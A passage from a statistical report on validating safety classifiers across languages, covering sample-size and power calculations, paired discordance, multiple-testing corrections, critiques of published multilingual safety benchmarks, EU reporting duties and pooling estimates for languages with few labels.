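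For small samples, the company can calculate power exactly. With 50 harmful messages in each language, there are 51 × 51 possible pairs of results. The company runs its test on every pair and adds up the probabilities of the pairs that pass. Alternatively, it can simulate the study a few thousand times and count the passes. *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials* recommends either approach and also advises calculating how often the test rejects an unacceptable treatment.

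For 50 harmful messages per language, a 10-point margin and no true loss, an exact calculation with Newcombe's interval gives a power of 49%, close to the formula's 51%. For the company's study, which had 500 harmful messages in English and 50 in Swahili, the formula gives 73%, but the exact power is about 57%. Even if the classifier were equally good in both languages, the company would have had a 43% chance of failing to show that any loss was within the margin.

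### When English is already well measured

The formula is too optimistic for unequal samples because it uses the same standard error for the pass mark as for the true sensitivities. As in the company's earlier result, the stricter tests calculate the pass mark from sensitivities exactly one margin apart. Marley-Zagar and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for this by using two standard errors.

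With equal samples, this adjustment barely changes the number of labels needed. In one of their examples, with success rates of 0.90 in both groups and a 5-point margin, the software gives 457 per group instead of 446. The best-fitting pair of sensitivities 5 points apart is about 0.92 and 0.87. Results vary less at 0.92 than at 0.90 and more at 0.87, so the two changes nearly cancel. If the English sensitivity is already known, only the Swahili figure can change, so its results vary more and no decrease in the English variation offsets this.

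| Harmful messages in English | Needed in Swahili, 10-point margin: simple formula | 10-point margin: general formula | 5-point margin: simple formula | 5-point margin: general formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as in Swahili | 112 | 122 | 446 | 457 |
| 500 | 63 | 91 | 402 | 436 |
| So many that sensitivity is known almost exactly | 56 | 83 | 223 | 283 |

By the simple formula, labelling more English messages can therefore reduce the number needed in Swahili from 446 to 223, but no further. With a 5-point margin, the company's 500 English messages provide little of that reduction. To have a good chance of passing, the company would need about nine times as many harmful Swahili messages as it has.

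These numbers also assume that the messages are unrelated. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives sample sizes for clustered data and finds the number of clusters by dividing the total sample size by the average cluster size. Suppose each Swahili user contributed five messages, and results for the same user's messages had a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, so the company would need about 982 messages from 197 users instead of 446 unrelated messages.

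### Paired messages and the discordance rate

If the company tests English messages and their Swahili translations, each pair produces a difference of 0 when the classifier gets both versions right or both wrong, +1 when it flags only the Swahili version, and −1 when it flags only the English one. Pairs with a difference of 0 add nothing to the variance. With no true loss, the variance of these differences is simply the discordance rate, D, so the number of pairs needed is

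n = (z₁ + z₂)² × D / m².

At 8% discordance and a 5-point margin, the paired formula gives 6.18 × 0.08 / 0.0025, or 198 pairs. Independent samples would require 446 harmful messages in each language. If the classifier's results in the two languages were unrelated, with a sensitivity of 0.90 in each, they would disagree in 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of pairs, and the paired formula would also give 446. Pairing saves labels only to the extent that the classifier tends to make the same mistakes in both languages.

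| Discordance rate | Pairs needed with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 6% (case A earlier) | 149 |
| 8% | 198 |
| 12% | 297 |
| 18% | 446 |
| 22% (case B earlier) | 545 |

This formula also somewhat underestimates the number of pairs needed. Tango's test, which uses a larger spread for its pass mark, needs about 230 pairs at 8% discordance. A true loss matters here too, and would increase the formula's result from 198 pairs to 547 if the classifier were 2 points worse in Swahili.

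Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and independent sample-size calculations for testing whether two language models perform differently on the same questions. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the paired calculation required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. Kotawala also warns that a shortcut for the paired calculation can give half the right number. The shortcut multiplies a calculator's sample size for independent groups by one minus the correlation between paired results, which works only if the calculator's figure includes the variation in both groups. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the right answer is 1,028 questions, but the shortcut can give 515. Researchers can check a calculator by entering these accuracies for independent groups. The result should be about 1,470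 per group, not 735.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the discordance rate in advance, and a small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate. In case A, 3 of 50 pairs were discordant, and the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 2% to 16%. The number of pairs needed with a 5-point margin could therefore range from about 50 to 400.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two tests on the same patients. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) discusses a study of whether an additional scan raises the sensitivity of pancreatic cancer diagnosis from 81% to 90%. The study needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on how often the two procedures agreed. The researchers planned to recalculate the number partway through. After 187 patients, simply putting the observed agreement into the formula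 gave 242.

McCray and colleagues advise against that simple method because the observed agreement is uncertain. If it had been slightly higher, the formula would have given a sample size of −22. They instead estimate the agreement from all the interim results, allowing only values that fit the assumed sensitivities. In their simulations, this kept the study's overall error rate stable.

A company could do something similar after 100 pairs. To avoid the temptation to stop as soon as the results look good, one person could count the discordant pairs and report only the total. The company can work out from the total how many more pairs it needs, but not which language the classifier performs better in.

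Tests for a difference also need many pairs. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, includes a comparison of refusals on 50 pairs of prompts. If the model treats 15 pairs differently, the test has 80% power only when about 84% of those differences go in the same direction. That is a gap of about 20 percentage points in refusal rates, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the gap is small.

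### Singh's tables for compressed models

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, then say that it performs as well as the original. Testing that claim poses the same statistical problem as comparing a classifier across two languages. Singh provides the most extensive data on discordance, having assembled 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed version on the same questions from published item-by-item results. The median discordance rate was 12%, more than five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

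Singh puts these rates into the paired formula to calculate how many questions a test of equivalence needs with a 2-point margin.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed, independent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 7,617 | 14.7 times |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 | 9.7 times |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 | 2.3 times |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 | 3.6 times |
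| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 | 4.2 times |

A test's difficulty is a poor guide to how many items it needs. GPQA has harder questions than MMLU but needs only about a third as many, because compression changes fewer of the answers.

The sample sizes in the tables are correct for a non-inferiority test with 80% power. Singh presents them as sizes for testing equivalence in both directions, but for that test they give about 60% power when there is no true difference. Reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 instead of 2,164 for MMLU.

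Singh also checked whether the published claims mentioned earlier, which came from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, rested on enough questions. One of the 17 claims did not meet the audit's criteria, and five others came with too little information for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough. Ten of the remaining 11 had enough questions for a 2-point margin, and the 39% correction would not change that. The paper on GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. Singh had to estimate its discordance rate from other comparisons, and 1,838 questions would have been enough if the true rate was 11.9% or lower instead of the estimated 13.0%. Readers couldn't check the claims themselves because the sources gave neither a margin nor the item-by-item results.

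A company can use Singh's formula for languages, but not Singh's discordance rates, which come from comparing two versions of a model on identical English text. A multilingual validation compares one classifier on two different texts, and translation may change more verdicts than compression does. The company therefore has to measure discordance for its own classifier in each target language. It has to do this separately for harmful and harmless messages, because sensitivity and specificity need separate tests. Singh also tells users to measure discordance for their own pair of models when a benchmark is missing from the tables.

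The savings from pairing don't carry over either. Many of the benchmark scores were near 50%, where independent results vary most, so pairing could remove a lot of variation. Results vary much less for a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90. At the same 12% discordance, pairing would reduce the number of harmful messages needed by a factor of only 1.5, rather than 4.2.

### From harmful messages to messages labelled

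The numbers so far are counts of harmful messages. To find 446 of them at 1% prevalence, the company would have to label about 44,600 randomly chosen messages. If each takes 30 seconds, one labeller would need about 370 hours.

| Prevalence | Messages to label for 446 harmful ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 892 |
| 20% | 2,230 |
| 5% | 8,920 |
| 1% | 44,600 |
| 0.05% | 892,000 |

These are averages, so the company would have only about an even chance of finding enough harmful messages. At 1% prevalence, it would need about 48,200 random messages to be 95% sure of finding 446. Sampling by classifier score, as described earlier, can reduce the amount of labelling, but the weighted results need a separate power calculation.

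Medical studies use the same conversion. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the example of an automated method for detecting fractures, with an expected sensitivity of 0.90. Estimating this to within 5 points takes about 139 patients with fractures, or 692 patients in total if 20% have one. That is enough to estimate sensitivity in one group, but far too few to compare two groups with a 5-point margin.

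*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes the usual procedure when both sensitivity and specificity matter. Researchers calculate how many diseased and how many healthy people they need, use the prevalence to convert each number into a total sample size, and choose the larger one. When harm is rare, sensitivity determines the total sample size.

To have an 80% chance of passing both tests with a 5-point margin, the company needs a balanced sample of 604 harmful and 604 harmless messages per language. This assumes that the two results are independent, in which case each test needs a power of about 89%.

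### Testing many languages at once

Suppose the company adds ten languages and the classifier works as well in each as in English. If the ten tests are independent and each has 80% power, all ten will pass 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, so the company would probably report a problem in at least one language where none exists. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each test needs about 98% power. With a 5-point margin, that takes 964 harmful messages per language instead of 446.

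Testing more languages also makes a false pass more likely. If the classifier's true loss is exactly the margin in all ten languages, each test has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, and the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that announced only the languages that passed would often include one that had passed by mistake.

These percentages assume a separate English sample for each comparison, or an English sensitivity that is known almost exactly. A company usually compares every language with the same English sample. If the classifier happens to do unusually well on that sample, all ten languages look worse by comparison. When the shared English sample is the same size as each of the others, the chance that all ten languages pass rises from 11% to about 38%, and the chance of at least one false pass falls from 40% to about 25%.

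Which error the company needs to control depends on what it wants to claim.

| Claim | What must pass | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable in all ten languages | All ten tests, each at the 5% level | None, but each test needs more power |
| Comparable in the languages that passed | Each named language, at a stricter level | Bonferroni or Holm |
| Comparable in Swahili, chosen before testing | The Swahili test, at the 5% level | None |
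| Comparable on average over ten languages | One test of the average loss | None, but the claim covers no single language |

The first claim needs no correction for the same reason that testing both sensitivity and specificity needs none: every test must pass.

The second claim does need a correction, because the company chooses the languages after seeing the results. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, as Marley-Zagar and colleagues recommend for comparing several treatments with one control. With ten languages, each test uses a level of 0.5%, and the number of harmful messages needed for 80% power with a 5-point margin rises from 446 to 841 per language. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It controls the same error rate and never passes fewer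 languages than Bonferroni.

With enough data, correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power only slightly. When Choi and colleagues applied Holm's method to their 12 equivalence tests, with 2,400 puzzles per language, the largest corrected p-value was only 0.0003.

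## What do published multilingual validations support?

A team needs about 450 human-labelled harmful items per language to show that a classifier's sensitivity is within 5 points of its sensitivity in English. Published multilingual validations usually use fewer. Many also don't measure how many harmful items the classifier misses, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have shown whether its sensitivity was that close.

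Four recent papers include human checks in nine or more languages. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and compared an LLM judge's labels with human labels in ten languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, made the same comparison for ten chatbot models in 12 South Asian languages. Zhao and colleagues had people check the labels in their benchmark, BABELSAFE. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, used an LLM judge in ten languages and recruited native speakers for nine of them.

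| Paper | Items per language | How the team chose them | What people's labels were used for | Within 5 points of English | Within 10 points of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 384 | Deliberately, for variety | Agreement with the judge, 91% to 96% | 3 of 9 languages | 9 of 9 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | About 250 | Stratified by language, model and topic | Agreement with the judge, kappa 0.57 to 0.69 | Not testable | Not testable |
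| Zhao and colleagues | 80, with ten annotations each | At random, 20 of each type | Agreement with labels from five language models, 80% to 84% | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Atil and colleagues | 100, but none in Swahili | Sampled from all responses | Agreement among people, alpha 0.70 to 0.86 | Not testable | Not testable |

The last two columns count the languages that pass a non-inferiority test against English using Newcombe's 90% interval. The test compares agreement because none of the four papers reports sensitivity against human labels in each language.

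### What 93% agreement leaves open

Shi and colleagues used GPT-5 as their main judge. Its judgments matched human judgments on 93.41% of the 3,840 responses they selected from three models for validation. The agreement rate in each of the ten languages corresponds to a whole number out of 384, so each language almost certainly contributed 384 responses. We can use these counts to calculate intervals for the difference in agreement rate between English and each other language.

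| Language | Responses on which GPT-5 and people agreed | Difference from English, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 368 of 384 | | |
| Chinese | 365 | −0.8 | −3.3 to +1.8 |
| Japanese | 363 | −1.3 | −3.9 to +1.3 |
| French | 360 | −2.1 | −4.8 to +0.6 |
| Spanish | 359 | −2.3 | −5.1 to +0.4 |
| German | 357 | −2.9 | −5.7 to −0.1 |
| Arabic | 356 | −3.1 | −6.0 to −0.4 |
| Russian | 355 | −3.4 | −6.3 to −0.6 |
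| Norwegian | 353 | −3.9 | −6.8 to −1.1 |
| Finnish | 351 | −4.4 | −7.4 to −1.5 |

All nine languages pass with a 10-point margin, so the data support a claim of comparable agreement at that margin if one accepts the sample. Only Chinese, Japanese and French pass with a 5-point margin. Singling out those three after seeing the results would require a correction for multiple tests, and with Holm's method only Chinese would still narrowly pass.

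These agreement figures don't establish sensitivity, because agreement counts misses and false alarms together. GPT-5 labelled about 40% of the three models' responses on the full benchmark as unsafe. If the validation sample had the same share, it contained about 154 unsafe responses per language. GPT-5's labels differed from the human labels on 16 English responses and 33 Finnish ones, but the paper doesn't report how many of these were misses and how many were false alarms.

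| Disagreements in English | Disagreements in Finnish | Sensitivity in English | Sensitivity in Finnish | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | All misses | 0.90 | 0.79 | −11 |
| All false alarms | All false alarms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All false alarms | All misses | 1.00 | 0.79 | −21 |
| All misses | All false alarms | 0.90 | 1.00 | +10 |

These cases are extreme, but the published figures don't rule any of them out. Readers could have calculated sensitivity directly if the number of misses and false alarms in each language had been published. The Japanese chapter of the joint exercise gave these counts, and without them its judge's low sensitivity would have gone unnoticed.

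Shi and colleagues deliberately chose 384 responses that varied in length, mixed languages or refused in different ways. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses in a judge, but the responses are not a random sample, so agreement on typical Finnish responses could easily lie outside the paper's bootstrap interval of 88.5% to 94.0%.

GPT-5 also received every question in English, which a classifier in live use wouldn't. The responses stayed in their original language. A judge that also had to understand the question in Finnish might do worse. When the harm was mainly in the image, the judge's instructions included the harmless-sounding question and the response but not the image.

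Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's reliability may vary between languages, and the variation is large enough to affect their results. On average, the 11 main models gave unsafe responses to 44.0% of Finnish requests and 37.5% of English ones, a gap of 6.5 points. The judgments of GPT-5, the judge, differed from people's on 8.6% of the Finnish validation responses. If all of these were false alarms and the rate held across the benchmark, the true Finnish figure would be about 35%. The models may well be less safe in Finnish, but the validation isn't precise enough to confirm a gap of this size.

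### Equal totals with different errors

Shi and colleagues repeated their main analyses with a second judge, Qwen-Guard. The overall rates of unsafe responses were similar, which they take as evidence that their findings are reliable. But similar overall rates can mislead, as the figures below for the English and Chinese responses of one model, Gemma-3, show.

| Source of the harm | Unsafe according to GPT-5 | Unsafe according to Qwen-Guard |
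|---|---|---|
| Mainly the image | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| Mainly the text | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Both sets together | 32.7% | 33.4% |

The totals differ by only 0.7 points, but Qwen-Guard was stricter than GPT-5 on one set and more lenient on the other, so their labels must differ on at least 4.3% of the responses. The true figure could be much higher, because opposite disagreements within each set also cancel out.

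The same problem arises when a team compares a judge's total with a human total. Suppose people mark 136 of 300 responses as unsafe and the judge marks 150. If the judge's 150 include all 136, the two sets of labels differ on 14 responses and match on 95%. If the judge's 150 include none of the 136, the labels differ on 286 responses and match on 5%. The totals alone are consistent with any sensitivity from 0 to 1, though nobody would expect 0 from a working judge.

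A matching total is still useful for estimating how often a chatbot responds unsafely, because misses and false alarms offset each other in that estimate. It is weak evidence that a classifier can catch individual self-harm messages. Misses and false alarms may also stop offsetting each other when the chatbot or language changes, as the two sets of Gemma-3 responses show.

### Kappa without an English baseline

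Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts in English, many of them about caste, religion or politics, and had native speakers translate them into 12 languages. Ten chatbot models produced 60,000 responses, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the responses. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

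The paper gives no kappa for English responses, so it is unknown whether this is worse than in English. The paper therefore can't support a claim that performance is comparable to English at any margin.

The validation also doesn't show that the judge works better in some of the 12 languages than in others. If the human labels had the same distribution as GPT-4o's labels, a kappa of 0.63 would correspond to agreement on about 76% of responses. With 250 responses per language, its standard error would be about 0.04. Twelve languages with the same true kappa would then typically show a gap of about 0.13 between the highest and lowest results. The observed gap is 0.12, so chance alone would explain it, although Hindi's lead over Nepali may be real.

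Some disagreements also have little to do with safety. The labelling guide lets annotators mark a response as safe if it contains an appropriate refusal, but it also has a separate label for refusals, so two people could read the same refusal correctly and choose different labels. GPT-4o's instructions define "unsafe" to include factual errors. Under a literal reading, a wrong answer to "What's the capital of Kerala?" would count as unsafe, and a chatbot that makes more factual errors in Odia would look more dangerous in that language. Annotators, but not GPT-4o, were also told to choose "unsafe" when a response felt 60/40 unsafe.

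In a separate analysis of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the GPT-4o judge had labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. They report the 33 as 8.25% false negatives, but that is a percentage of all 400 responses, not of the unsafe ones. Sensitivity can be roughly estimated from the full set, where GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of responses unsafe. If the same rate applies to the 400, it labelled about 75 unsafe, of which about 60 were unsafe and 15 harmless. It therefore caught about 60 of 93 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of roughly 0.65 (Wilson interval 0.54 to 0.73). Each of the 12 languages would have only about eight unsafe responses, far too few to compare languages.

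The judge's errors also weaken the paper's most striking result. GPT-4o gave a chatbot's responses to all 12 translations of a prompt the same label only 12.8% of the time, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that chatbots' safety behaviour changes with the language. But some of the variation in labels must come from the judge. If GPT-4o and the annotators each chose the right label 87% of the time, independently, they would agree about as often as the observed 76%. At that accuracy, GPT-4o would label 12 responses identically only 0.87¹² = 19% of the time, even if they all deserved the same label.

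This calculation probably exaggerates the judge's share, because a difficult prompt tends to cause the same error in several languages. Chatbots almost certainly do behave differently across these languages, but 12.8% is a poor estimate of how often, because requiring 12 labels to match exactly turns moderate judge error into very low agreement.

### Checking labels instead of the classifier

Zhao and colleagues used human labels to check the reference labels in BABELSAFE. Five language models had labelled the items, and the team had kept an item only if at least four of them agreed. The validation of PolyGuard's data, which used 50 items per language, also checked reference labels. Neither check measures how well any deployed classifier works.

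In each of the 13 language settings, ten people annotated 20 direct requests, 20 disguised ones, 20 with added text designed to fool guard models, and 20 chatbot responses. Their first or primary language matched that of the items. They agreed with the models' labels on 88.1% of annotations for direct requests but 72.6% for responses. Overall agreement was 81.6%. By language, the average over the four types ranged from 80.1% in Korean and Spanish to 84.1% in Chinese.

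Each language has 800 annotations, but they cover only 80 items. Korean is 3.4 points below English. If one treats the annotations as independent, the 90% interval for the difference is −6.5 to −0.2 points, which would show that the labels are slightly worse in Korean but within a 10-point margin. If annotations of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 annotations carry about as much information as 145 independent ones, and the interval becomes −10.8 to +4.1. This interval extends past the 10-point margin, so Korean fails, and even the direction of the difference is uncertain. The verdicts in the first table assume a correlation of 0.5 because the paper doesn't report the actual value.

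Careless annotators alone don't explain the low agreement on responses. If every label had been right and each annotator had agreed with it 72.6% of the time, independently and on every item, a majority of the ten would have confirmed about 89% of the labels. The majority confirmed only 215 of 260 (82.7%). For the other 45, most annotators chose the opposite label or the vote was tied. BabelGuard-7B's sensitivity of 0.49 on responses, reported earlier, therefore depends on a set of labels in which about one in six lacked majority support from native speakers.

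Discarding items on which the models disagreed removes many wrong labels, but it also removes many of the borderline cases on which classifiers are most likely to fail. If the models disagreed more often in Turkish than in English, the Turkish test lost more of its hard items and became easier relative to the English test.

### Agreement among people, but not with the judge

Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o to label responses as safe, unsafe or invalid. To verify its labels, they asked native speakers to annotate a sample of 100 responses per language. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.70 to 0.76 in the other seven languages. This shows that people could apply the labels fairly consistently, which is necessary for validating GPT-4o as a judge. However, the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with GPT-4o,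 so these results don't validate its labels.

The difference in alpha would also complicate any later comparison between the languages. If half the sampled responses were unsafe and the annotators made independent mistakes, an alpha of 0.86 implies that each English annotator was right about 96% of the time, and the Bengali alpha of 0.70 implies about 92%. A judge that was 95% accurate in both languages would then agree with a single annotator on 92% of English responses and 88% of Bengali ones, a four-point gap caused by the annotators' different error rates.

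The paper includes results for Swahili, although the team had not found a Swahili annotator to check the judge, GPT-4o. The missing check matters more for small differences than for large ones. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, GPT-4o labelled 2.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's responses unsafe in English and 39.5% in Swahili. The judge would have to be wrong about more than a third of the Swahili responses to create that gap by itself, so Qwen2.5-14B is very probably less safe in Swahili. When GPT-4o was also the chatbot being tested, the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%. An unvalidated judge could easily have produced that difference of three responses.

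Atil and colleagues also trained small safety classifiers and tested them in all ten languages, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. One classifier, built on a language model called MiniLM, had an F1 of 0.87 on responses to jailbreaks written as logical formulas. Its F1 was 0.68 on responses from models that weren't used in its training to ordinary harmful requests. The researchers conclude that this classifier generalises well to jailbreaks but not to other models' responses to ordinary requests.

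The drop may come almost entirely from the difference in prevalence. According to the paper's tables, about 47% of responses to the logic jailbreaks were unsafe, compared with 15% of responses to ordinary requests. With these shares, the reported precision and recall imply the following error rates.

| | Logic jailbreaks | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 47% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.89 |
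| Precision | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Implied false positive rate | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| F1 as reported | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| F1 if 47% were unsafe | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On ordinary requests, the classifier missed more unsafe responses but raised fewer false alarms. If unsafe responses were equally common in both sets, its F1 would be the same on both. These numbers are approximate because the classifier was trained to treat invalid responses as unsafe, while the shares above exclude them.

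Comparisons of F1 between languages have the same weakness, because F1 depends on the share of responses that are unsafe. Across the five models tested on ordinary requests, 6.3% of English responses and 28.3% of Telugu responses were unsafe. At those rates, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.13 in both languages would have an F1 of 0.47 in English and 0.80 in Telugu. Atil and colleagues report the gap in F1 between the best and worst languages for each version of their classifier, but these gaps can't be interpreted without the sensitivity and false positive rate in each language.

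### How most multilingual test sets come about

More effort went into these four papers than into many others. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025. It describes automatic translation of an existing test as the most basic way to build a multilingual one, and cites eight studies that relied on it alone. In other studies, people checked a small part of the translations, translated everything by hand or wrote new items. Some studies used existing safety classifiers to assign the labels, so a high score for a new classifier on those tests may mean only that it resembles an old one.

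The datasets in the review cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. About 90% of them include at least one language from the group with the most digital text and language technology, and 7.7% include one from the group with almost none. Around a fifth include a language from the Niger-Congo family, to which Swahili belongs. Many languages have no published validation.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that it is difficult to combine the results of several published studies, as a company with few labels of its own might hope to do. Researchers name and define categories of harm differently, and the number of categories ranges from one to 44. Some papers don't specify which variety of a language they tested, so a result for "Portuguese" may come from Brazil, Portugal or both. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly include adversarial examples, items designed to get past safety measures. A classifier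 can do much worse on such items, as PolyGuard did on disguised requests, so two studies with different shares of them could report very different results for the same classifier.

### Accuracy by language in EU law

Large online platforms have a legal duty to publish figures of this kind. Under Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reports on content moderation must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated systems. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language of the member states. The EU has 24 official languages.

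The duty demands broader coverage than any of the four papers attempted, but it is much less strict about method. Neither legal article defines accuracy, sets a minimum number of human labels or requires a confidence interval. Platforms could therefore publish figures that look alike but measure different things.

| Possible indicator | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of automatic removals that reviewers confirm | Precision | Harmful posts that the system missed |
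| Share of automatic removals reversed on appeal | Errors that users contested successfully | Misses, and wrong removals that nobody appealed |
| Share of all posts with the right decision | Accuracy | Almost everything about rare harms |
| Share of harmful posts that the system caught | Sensitivity | Wrong removals |

Appeal figures are especially hard to compare between languages. If users who write in Maltese appeal less often than users who write in German, perhaps because the appeal form is harder for them to use, the system will appear to make fewer mistakes in Maltese. Overall accuracy is also a poor basis for comparison, because most posts break no rule and so it looks excellent in every language.

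Measuring sensitivity would require far more labelling. With the sample sizes calculated earlier and a prevalence of 1%, a platform would have to label about 334,000 random posts in total to estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 5 points in each of the 24 languages. Showing with 80% power that each language's sensitivity is within 5 points of a reference language's would take more than a million labels. In the smaller languages, a platform may not have enough harmful posts.

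## What can be done when a language has only a few dozen labels?

Showing that a classifier loses less than 5 points of sensitivity in a new language takes about 450 harmful messages, more than many companies will ever collect. Suppose a company has added Kinyarwanda, where labellers have found only 30 harmful messages. The classifier flagged 21 of them, a sensitivity of 0.70 with a Wilson interval of 0.52 to 0.83. In the company's other languages, sensitivity averages 0.88. The company could use the results from those languages to make the Kinyarwanda estimate more precise, label more messages in stages, or accept that the classifier works less well in Kinyarwanda and correct the figures it reports.

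### Borrowing from other languages

A hierarchical model treats the languages as related but not identical. It assumes that their true sensitivities follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each measured sensitivity varies around the true one with a sampling variance d. The best estimate for one language is then a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the language's own result) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + d).

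For Kinyarwanda, d is 0.70 × 0.30 / 30 = 0.007. If σ is 0.04, the weight on the language's own result is 0.0016 / 0.0086 = 0.19, and the estimate is 0.19 × 0.70 + 0.81 × 0.88 = 0.85.

| Standard deviation between languages (σ) | Weight on the Kinyarwanda result | Pooled estimate | 95% interval | Probability that sensitivity is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 10% |
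| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 66% |

The same 21 hits can therefore suggest that the classifier is probably adequate or probably inadequate, depending on how much sensitivity usually varies between languages. The company has to estimate this variation, σ, from its other languages, and a handful of languages is too few to estimate it well. Suppose σ is really 0.04 and there are ten other languages with 50 harmful messages each. Sampling error alone would give their measured sensitivities a standard deviation of about 0.046. In roughly one case in six, the measured sensitivities will vary less than that, and a simple estimate of σ will be zero. The model's estimate for Kinyarwanda would then not depend on the Kinyarwanda data at all. A Bayesian version avoids this extreme by averaging over all plausible values of σ.

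The bell curve is also a rough approximation for 30 messages. A Beta distribution is a more suitable model of the true sensitivities, and using one is like adding imaginary messages to the sample. A σ of 0.04 adds 65 imaginary messages, 88% of them flagged, and gives an estimate of 0.82, compared with 0.85 from the bell curve. A σ of 0.10 adds only about ten and gives 0.74, compared with 0.77. Bowyer and colleagues warn that such informative priors make intervals narrower but can introduce bias if they aren't well justified.

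Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested pooling on data for which they knew the right answers. They estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from samples of about 27 questions per type. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.082 when they used only each type's own questions. Pulling every estimate towards a common average hardly reduced this error. It fell to 0.061 when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and to 0.059 when they let related task types share more information.

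A company would need similarly useful information about its languages, such as the classifier's sensitivity on a translated test set in each one. It could also pool more information across related languages. Bansal and Mishra sorted 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly a language model represents them. These clusters are a possible starting point, but they did not check whether classifiers' error rates against human labels are similar across the languages in a cluster.

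### When pooling hides a failing language

One baseline gives every group the overall average. *SureMap* (2024) points out that this estimate is biased unless all the groups are equal. In small samples, it can still be more accurate than separate estimates because it varies much less. This suits a company that wants small errors on average over 30 languages, but not speakers of the one language in which the classifier fails.

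Suppose true sensitivity in Kinyarwanda is 0.60. With 30 harmful messages and a σ of 0.04, the pooled estimate will typically be about 0.83. Doubling the sample to 60 harmful messages would lower it only to 0.80. A company that requires a sensitivity of at least 0.80 could easily conclude that the classifier was good enough while it missed 40% of harmful messages in Kinyarwanda.

The intervals don't necessarily reveal the problem either. In the tests by Kawano and colleagues, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but this is an average over all 34 task types. The average would still be 95% if the intervals contained the true value 97% of the time for 33 task types and only 30% of the time for the last.

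A better check is to fit the model to the other languages and calculate how likely the Kinyarwanda result would be. The Beta version of the model predicts 21 or fewer hits out of 30 about 2% of the time with a σ of 0.04, and about 10% of the time with a σ of 0.10. The low result is therefore a reason to doubt that Kinyarwanda resembles the other languages as closely as a σ of 0.04 implies. It isn't proof, because among ten languages that fit the model, at least one would give a result this surprising about a fifth of the time. But it is a reason to collect the next labels in Kinyarwanda, and the company should always publish the unpooled 21 of 30 beside the pooled estimate.

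Pooling also spreads errors between languages. *Model-based metrics* (2021), which applies pooling to small groups of people, notes that it makes the groups' estimates correlated. If poor labels inflate the sensitivity estimates for several large languages, the estimate for Kinyarwanda rises too.

The strongest objection to using a pooled estimate as evidence of comparable performance is that the model partly assumes performance is comparable. With a mean sensitivity of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.04 across languages, the model gives a language with no labels a 98% probability of sensitivity above 0.80. A company could therefore claim to have validated its classifier in a language that nobody had tested. Pooling helps decide which languages need attention and gives a best guess for each, but a claim that performance in a language is comparable has to be based on that language's own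 labels.

### Labelling in stages

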